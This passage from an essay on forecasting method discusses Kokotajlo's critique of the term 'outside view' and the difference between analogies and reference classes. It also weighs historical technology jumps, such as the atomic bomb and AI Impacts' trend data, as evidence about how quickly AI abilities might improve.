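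Muehlhauser also recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the class. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write the scenario "AI 2027", wanted to drop the phrase entirely. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought the others gained unearned credibility from the success of reference classes in forecasting experiments.

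Kokotajlo would rather people name the specific method they are using. He calls a comparison an analogy if it has few cases or loose similarities, and reserves "reference class" for something stricter. By that standard, Flyvbjerg's roads are a reference class and the human jump is an analogy. He quotes someone who said that we must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen AI take off many times.

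He also objects to the common practice of making one forecast from past cases and another from causes, then combining them by intuition. That criticism applies to any procedure that uses made-up probabilities, including the one above, whose figures are no better than the judgments behind them. Writing the figures down at least lets a reader identify where she disagrees, for example about the chance of a remaining shared cause rather than about the history.

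One reviewer found Kokotajlo's advice too absolute, because a term can mark a real distinction even if people misuse it. Another reader kept using both terms, one for reasoning from patterns and the other for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo said the milder advice to say more precisely what you mean was very sensible, but he stood by his own.

### Past cases as a source of ideas

A past case that no longer changes a forecast can still help a forecaster decide what to look for. The Atlantic flight, for example, gives a forecaster reason to check whether some ability of AI is improving quickly without yet having much effect, and what is holding it back. The forecaster can then investigate that in AI directly, without using the airplane as evidence.

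A commenter on Korzekwa's post thought even this was a waste of time. He argued that anyone who wanted to foresee the atomic bomb should have studied the masses of uranium and the elements it splits into, which show how much energy fission would release, and that they would have learned nothing from the history of explosives. He is right that the masses were better evidence. But someone has to think of measuring them, and knowing that technologies sometimes improve suddenly when people find a new source of energy is a reason to look for one.

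His other complaint is harder to answer. With enough freedom to choose the measure and the period, people can find either a smooth curve or a sudden jump behind any invention. The atomic bomb was a huge leap in power per pound, but not in power per dollar. Early bombs cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, even excluding development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,000. An idea taken from history is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong, so the forecaster should choose the measure before she looks at the data.

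A forecaster can test Christiano's explanation of the human jump, that an ability can leap when nothing has been working to improve it, in this way. If he is right, jumps should be rarer in the things people care about most. A later version of the study by AI Impacts (2015) sorts its trends by what they measure:

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| A secondary feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 11 |
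| A technical feature, such as the temperature at which a material superconducts | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 |

This is what Christiano's explanation predicts. If every kind of trend had the same chance of a large jump, the chance that none of six trends had one would be only about 5 percent. But the trends aren't independent, because a single pyramid set several of the height records. The table also includes jumps from poorly defined trends. Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question still to investigate. A new set of trends, chosen without regard to whether they had jumped, would be a much better test.
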